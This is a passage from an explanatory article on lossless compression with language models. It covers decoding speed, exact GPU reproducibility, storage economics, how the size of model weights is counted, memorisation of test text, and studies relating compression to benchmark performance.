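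Both teams trained on enwik8, the first tenth of enwik9, so their results overstate how well their models compress unseen text. L3TC's 12-million-parameter model reaches 0.90 bpb on enwik8. Subtracting enwik8 from the enwik9 total gives about 1.32 bpb on the other 900 MB, the same as for the 3.2-million-parameter model. The additional parameters helped only with text that the model had seen in training. The largest OmniZip model appears to beat ts_zip by about 10%, but if it had memorised enwik8 perfectly, its rate on the rest of enwik9 would be 1.09 bpb, no better than ts_zip's.

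### What limits the speed

A decoder recovers one token at a time, so it must run the model once for every token. To make better use of the GPU, programs split a file into many streams and decode one token from each at the same time. In tests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* reports 55.8 KB/s from 1,024 streams, and its figures imply only about 0.26 KB/s from a single stream. The disadvantage of splitting is that every stream starts without context.

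The coding step can take longer than running the model. Qwen2.5 produces about 151,000 probabilities for each token, and a conventional program copies all of them to the CPU, which turns them into coding intervals. Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, found that this work took 97% of the time in a program based on Hugging Face's Transformers library. The next token is already known during encoding, so only its interval is needed. Calculating just this interval on the GPU cut the coder's share to 1% and made compression about 19 times faster. Their speeds across tests range from about 35 KB/s in the main comparison to a stated maximum of 181 KB/s on an A100.

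Specialised software for running language models was slower than the standard library, although Adams and colleagues had expected it to help. One such program, vLLM, ran at 37% of the library's speed. It is designed to schedule many independent requests, whereas a compressor needs the next prediction for every stream in strict order.

Decoding needs a different solution, because the decoder doesn't have the next token in advance. In *The Invocation Bottleneck*, the CPU sends the GPU one number per stream, the current position within the coding interval, and the GPU finds the matching token. This change raised decoding speed from 14.3 to 43.2 KB/s on Wikipedia text. The model then took 80% of the time, and even an instant coder could have raised the speed by only about 10%.

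### Making the predictions match

Rounding differences between the encoder and the decoder often arise because the order of additions in GPU software depends on the number of positions in each call to the model. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2048 + 1 rounds to 2048, so (2048 + 1) − 2048 gives 0, while 2048 + (1 − 2048) gives 1. Kipf and colleagues avoid the problem by using the same batch size for compression and decompression, so the encoder must also process each stream token by token.

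*The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* instead uses batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU routines that add the numbers for each position in the same order regardless of how many other positions are in the call. The encoder can then process whole blocks and still produce exactly the same predictions as the decoder. This and the changes to the coding step raised encoding speed from 14.1 to 81.1 KB/s.

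These kernels guarantee a match only on the same GPU architecture. To save time, the authors also tried a program in which a small model handles the tokens it can predict correctly and a larger model handles the rest. With 16-bit arithmetic, this program failed to restore some files even with the new kernels. The authors did not find the cause and had to switch to slower 32-bit arithmetic.

Nacrith likewise needs the same GPU architecture, mathematics library and driver version to decode a file exactly. ts_zip's results do not depend on the model of GPU or CPU or on the number of processor threads, so a file compressed on one machine can be restored on another. However, Bellard does not promise compatibility between versions, so a newer version may not be able to restore files saved years earlier.

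### Accepting larger files for faster decoding

Once the coding step is efficient, a decoder can save time by predicting several tokens in one call, but this makes the file larger. Suppose a text continues with either "New York" or "Los Angeles", and both are equally likely. If the decoder recovers the words in order, the first takes one bit and the second almost none. If it predicts both words at once, it doesn't know the first when it predicts the second, so each word takes one bit.

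With six tokens per call, Qwen2.5 decoded Wikipedia text 1.9 times as fast, but the compressed size doubled from 0.88 to 1.78 bits per byte (bpb). The program's top guess was right half the time for the next token and only 10% of the time for the sixth. On source code the compressed size tripled to 1.76 bpb, worse than xz. The method is most useful with few streams, since it made decoding 5.7 times as fast with one stream but only 1.4 times as fast with 1,024.

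A simple rank code offers a smaller saving. It decoded Wikipedia text 10% faster than arithmetic coding but added 0.43 bpb. *The Invocation Bottleneck* concludes that arithmetic coding is the better choice at any speed both methods can reach. *LLM-based Source Code Compression via Thresholded Symbol Ranking* (2026) is more favourable to ranks. On source code, its methods compressed up to 37% better and ran up to 40% faster than earlier compressors based on language models, but were still slower than general-purpose compressors.

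### Comparison with conventional compressors

*The Invocation Bottleneck* reports the following speeds, averaged over ten Wikipedia files of about 1 MB each. The language model ran on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU.

| Method | bpb | Compression | Decompression |
|---|---|---|---|
| zstd, level 19 | 2.46 | 4.5 MB/s | 1,246 MB/s |
| xz, level 9 | 2.41 | 3.2 MB/s | 107 MB/s |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, conventional program | 0.89 | 0.014 MB/s | 0.014 MB/s |
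| Qwen2.5-0.5B, improved program | 0.88 | 0.081 MB/s | 0.043 MB/s |

Files compressed with xz are 2.7 times as large as the improved program's, but zstd, a fast general-purpose compressor, decompresses almost 29,000 times as quickly as the improved program. Short files also favour the pretrained model, because they give xz little earlier text to draw on. When the authors joined the ten files together, xz improved from 2.41 to 2.17 bpb and the language model from 0.88 to 0.81.

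The most plausible use is cold storage, for data that an organisation must keep but rarely reads. Adams and colleagues cite a study of Amazon's Redshift database service in which 86.6% of tables had no additions or deletions during the monitoring period. Such tables need compressing only once, but queries may still read them often, and each read would require slow decompression.

In January 2026, Kipf and colleagues estimated how long the savings on storage would take to cover the cost of GPU time. Storing a tebibyte (about 1.1 trillion bytes) on Amazon's S3 service cost $240 a year. A language model would take 10 years to recover its cost compared with leaving the data uncompressed, and 120 years compared with using a conventional compressor, which already removes most of the storage bill at very little expense. These figures include the GPU time for compression, but reading the data back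 would cost about as much again.

Faster software shortens the wait proportionally. The November improvements made compression of Wikipedia text almost six times as fast as with the program Kipf and colleagues had released, but even a sixfold reduction in cost would leave a wait of about 20 years against conventional compressors. Kipf and colleagues expect language models to break even within the next decade if the price of GPU computing keeps falling faster than the price of storage.

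## What a smaller file shows about the model behind it

Mahoney and Hutter treat a small compressed file as evidence that the model behind it contains a great deal of knowledge about language and the world. The evidence is weaker if the model takes up more space than the file, was already trained on the text, or compresses it well because it was tuned to that one text. Even without these advantages, a model could compress well and still do poorly at other tasks.

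### Counting the model

Delétang and colleagues gave two rates for each compressor they tested. The raw rate is the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The adjusted rate also counts the model's weights, at two bytes per parameter. Their largest model was Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Its raw rate on enwik9 was 8.3% (0.66 bpb), well below NNCP's 10.7%. Its adjusted rate was 14,008.3%, because the weights take up 140 times as much space as the uncompressed file.

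A pretrained model can save more space than it takes up if people use it to compress enough text. ts_zip needs less text than most because its model is small. It compresses enwik9 to 135.4 MB. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Fabrice Bellard's TS Zip (2024)* gives the size of the download as 159,228,453 bytes, which is plausible for 169 million parameters of 8 bits each. Together they take 294.7 MB, compared with 197.4 MB for xz and its decompressor. That total would rank about 144th among the 215 programs on Mahoney's March 2026 list.

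For each gigabyte of similar text, ts_zip saves 61.9 MB over xz. Dividing 159.2 by 61.9 shows that the download pays for itself after about 2.6 GB. The same calculation for three of the models that Delétang and colleagues tested gives much larger amounts:

| Model | Size of model | Raw rate on enwik9 | Adjusted rate | Text needed to overtake xz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ts_zip | 0.16 GB | 13.5% | 29.5% | 2.6 GB |
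| Chinchilla 1B | 2 GB | 11.3% | 211.3% | about 24 GB |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 GB | 8.9% | 1,408.9% | about 130 GB |
| Chinchilla 70B | 140 GB | 8.3% | 14,008.3% | about 1,200 GB |

The break-even point depends on the competitor. With the settings Bellard used for xz on the *ts_zip* page, xz produces a larger file of 213.4 MB, and ts_zip breaks even after 2.0 GB of text. Against bsc, which compresses enwik9 to 163.9 MB in 23 seconds, ts_zip breaks even after 5.6 GB. Sixteen programs on Mahoney's list compress enwik9 to a smaller size than ts_zip does, even when ts_zip's download isn't counted, so at these rates ts_zip would never break even against them.

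People who compress many files can reasonably spread the size of the weights across all of them, since they need only one copy. If the text is newer than the weights, the weights can't already contain it, and the raw rate is a fair measure of how well the model predicts. The adjusted rate, which counts the weights, measures whether they save more space than they take up for a given amount of text. Delétang and colleagues trained Transformers of different sizes on enwik8 and found that each amount of test data had a best model size, beyond which the extra parameters took up more space than they saved. A one-gigabyte test that counts weights therefore favours small models, even if larger ones predict better.

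The raw rates also include a result that memorised text does not easily explain. Delétang and colleagues converted greyscale image patches and recorded speech into strings of characters and gave them to Chinchilla 70B in pieces of 2,048 bytes. It compressed the images to 48.0% of their size and the speech to 21.0%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, an image format, and 30.3% for FLAC, an audio format. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.) Chinchilla was trained on text, so it had to pick up the patterns from the earlier bytes of each piece, which is called in-context learning. A Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on enwik8, more than doubled the size of both kinds of data.

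In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) looked for models small enough to beat standard compressors even when their weights count toward the compressed size. They trained Transformers of 0.8 to 40.3 MB on 165 GB of text, images, audio or mixtures of these, then tested them on a gigabyte of each from other sources. With weights counted, the best models beat the standard compressors and roughly matched NNCP. They compressed audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 51% for NNCP and 54% for FLAC. They failed to beat standard compressors on types of data missing from their training. A pretrained model can thus save enough space on a single gigabyte to make up for the size of its weights, but these models lacked Chinchilla's ability to adapt to unfamiliar data.

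### Text the model has already seen

Wikipedia is a standard part of the training data for language models, including Chinchilla. A model that has read an article many times may predict it partly from memory, so its score on enwik8 or enwik9 can overstate how well it would predict new text.

Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that memorization had helped their own result on text8, so they also tested a Project Gutenberg book released in May 2023. LLaMA-7B needed 19% more bits per character for the book than for text8. Memorization could account for some of the gap, but the book might also be harder to predict than the encyclopedia text in text8. The book may also not have been new to the model, since Project Gutenberg mostly republishes old books and other copies may have been online for years.

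Tacconelli used a text with a firmer date, the technical report of the British government's English Indices of Deprivation 2025. It appeared in October 2025, a year after the release of SmolLM2, the language model in Nacrith. The version of ts_zip in the Hacker News discussion dates from March 2024, so neither model can have been trained on the report. The table compares the report with *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which was almost certainly in SmolLM2's training data.

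| Program | *Alice*, 152 KB (bpb) | 2025 report, 334 KB (bpb) |
|---|---|---|
| xz | 2.551 | 1.739 |
| cmix v21 | 1.635 | 1.148 |
| ts_zip | 1.142 | 0.964 |
| Nacrith | 0.918 | 0.723 |

Nacrith did better on the unseen report, and Tacconelli concludes that its results on the standard files do not come mainly from memorisation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the report is easier to compress. Both xz and cmix, neither of which has *Alice* stored in it, also did better on the report. Nacrith's lead over these programs is more informative, and it was smaller on the report. Nacrith's file was 44% smaller than cmix's for *Alice* and 37% smaller for the report. Compared with xz's, it was 64% smaller for *Alice* and 58% smaller for the report.

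Memorisation may have contributed to the larger leads on *Alice*, but the report is also more than twice as long, which gives cmix more text to learn from. Most of the lead remains on the report. However, the government had published earlier editions, and the 2025 edition may repeat passages from them that SmolLM2 was trained on.

Having a text in the training data does not guarantee a small file. Nacrith needed 1.304 bpb for Shakespeare's *As You Like It*, 80% more than for the report, although the play was almost certainly in SmolLM2's training data. A model with 135 million parameters can memorise only a little of its training data, and SmolLM2's contained far more modern prose than Elizabethan English. Larger models can memorise more, so Nacrith's result on the report can't rule out a bigger effect from memorisation for Chinchilla 70B.

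### Tuning to one public file

Online learners such as cmix and NNCP begin with almost no knowledge of the text, but their programmers know which file the programs will compress. In lecture slides from January 2026, Fraser doubts that the best Hutter Prize entries reveal much about intelligence. He argues that a model of deeper meaning, such as how a discourse is structured, takes more space than it saves, because most of Wikipedia is predictable without it. Winning programs often exploit the file's markup and the conventions of English Wikipedia instead. According to Fraser, nobody knows whether these programs are learning syntax, meaning or just formatting. He thinks that PAQ8, an older compressor related to cmix, probably doesn't overfit, but that more recent entries do.

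The scoring rule limits tuning to enwik9 because it counts the program's size, which grows with every hand-written rule. An entry that wins by exploiting link brackets has found a real regularity in enwik9, but its score is not good evidence of how well it models text in general. For instance, reordering the articles helped cmix a great deal on enwik9 but saved almost nothing on enwik8.

Tacconelli's figures allow a rough check of how well cmix compresses text that nobody tuned it for. Its output is 45% smaller than xz's on enwik9, 36% smaller on *Alice* and 34% smaller on the 2025 report. The smaller advantage on the last two doesn't necessarily indicate overfitting, because cmix learns as it compresses and these short files gave it far less text to learn from. Most of its advantage therefore seems to be general. The check doesn't cover fx2-cmix, which has more features designed for enwik9.

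A contest can prevent entrants from tuning their compressors to its test files by keeping those files secret. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) describes one that used sixteen files of different kinds. The organisers published some for development, kept the others hidden for testing, and received 117 valid compressors. They conclude that hidden tests and external datasets are important for judging whether a compressor generalises. Their rules limited the decompressor to 1 MB, enough for about half a million parameters at two bytes each, which in practice excludes pretrained language models. A mixture of file types also tests knowledge about language and the world less directly than an encyclopedia does.

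### Compression and performance on other tasks

The most direct test is to measure compression and ability separately and compare them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for 31 public language models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. As a stand-in for intelligence, they used average scores on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. To measure compression, they calculated bits per character on web pages, Python code from GitHub and mathematics papers, with about 100 million characters or more for each area. They used text from June to October 2023 to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on it, and gave every model the same 1,900-token context window.

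A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rise in a perfectly straight line as the number of bits falls. Huang and colleagues found −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area. The line's predictions missed the overall scores by about 3 percentage points, about as much as rewording a prompt can change a score. Individual benchmarks also fitted well, with correlations of −0.951 for a trivia test and −0.881 for a common-sense test on which most models already scored above 80%.

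How well compression predicts benchmark scores depends on the text being compressed. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. A single file such as enwik9 should therefore be a better guide to some abilities than to others. Huang and colleagues also left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because of signs that Qwen's training data included benchmark questions. These models scored higher than their compression predicted, so excluding them, though reasonable, makes the reported fit closer.

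The overall figure can cover only the 19 general-purpose models out of the 31, because the specialised ones took only the tests in their own area. A larger model with more training usually compresses better and also scores higher, so the correlation can't show that better compression produces the ability. The models are also similar to one another, so the correlation gives no reason to expect the same relationship for a program built as differently as cmix.

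Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Further training to answer questions or follow instructions makes a model more useful but worse at predicting arbitrary text. Developers now also use this later training to improve mathematics and programming, and how well a base model compresses text can't reflect those gains.

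Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tried the earlier comparison on newer programming models and at first found no clear correlation. They suspected that the scores were unreliable, because base models often give an answer in the wrong format or leave a placeholder where the code should be. StarCoder2-3B, for example, produced 136 empty answers on one Python benchmark. Brief training on 4,995 correctly formatted examples cut this to one. They trained every model this way, then tested them all on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several languages. They measured compression mainly on GitHub projects created between May and November 2024.

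The correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score was −0.956. On such a curve, equal savings in bits multiply the score by the same factor. If saving 0.1 bits raised a score from 20 to 30, saving another 0.1 would raise it to 45. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that Huang and colleagues saw a straight line because they looked at only part of the curve. Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing how well both versions fitted, so the exact shape is less certain than the strength of the relationship. Both papers find that models that need fewer bits for unseen code are better at programming.

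*Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* (Haddadi and Teahan, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample. Haddadi and Teahan used LLaMA-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, to compress about 100 MB of text in each of several languages. The correct token was among the model's top 15 guesses more often in Chinese (30.5% of the time) than in Farsi (17.0%), yet the Chinese file shrank less, to 40.3% of its original size compared with 34.2% for the Farsi file.

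Accuracy is measured per token and the compression ratio per byte, which probably explains much of the difference. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, a Chinese character takes three bytes and is often a whole word. A Farsi letter takes two bytes, and the first has only four common values. A byte of Chinese therefore tends to carry more information. Suppose a Chinese token takes 9 bits and covers 3 bytes, while a Farsi token takes 12 bits and covers 5. The model predicts the Chinese token better, but the Farsi token compresses better, to 30% of its original size compared with 37.5% for the Chinese.

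The conventional compressors in the same tests support this explanation, since they all did worse on the Chinese file too. The method used in xz reduced it to 30.2% of its original size, compared with 13.3% for Farsi. The language model's file was 56% larger than the best conventional result in Chinese and 157% larger in Farsi. By that comparison, the model did better on Chinese, which it also predicted more accurately.

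The top-15 figure also ignores how many bits each miss takes. A correct token in 16th place and one in 50,000th place both count as misses, but the second takes many more bits. Most tokens in both languages were misses. Haddadi and Teahan also followed FineZip in compressing ranks with bzip2, which discards the model's probabilities. Their program compressed enwik8 to 2.24 bpb, about twice what ts_zip achieves with a much smaller model. Its file sizes are therefore a poor measure of how well LLaMA-3.2-1B can predict text, and weak evidence against a link between compression and ability.

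In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Haddadi and Teahan replaced each English letter in enwik8 with another, using the same substitutions throughout. The conventional compressors did as well as before, because the same patterns remained in different letters. The output of the language model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, more than doubled to 5.07 bits per byte, about the same as coding single bytes by their frequency. The model evidently could not solve the cipher, although a person could do so from a few paragraphs and then predict the text almost as well as the original. Its good compression of ordinary English therefore depended on having learned English beforehand.
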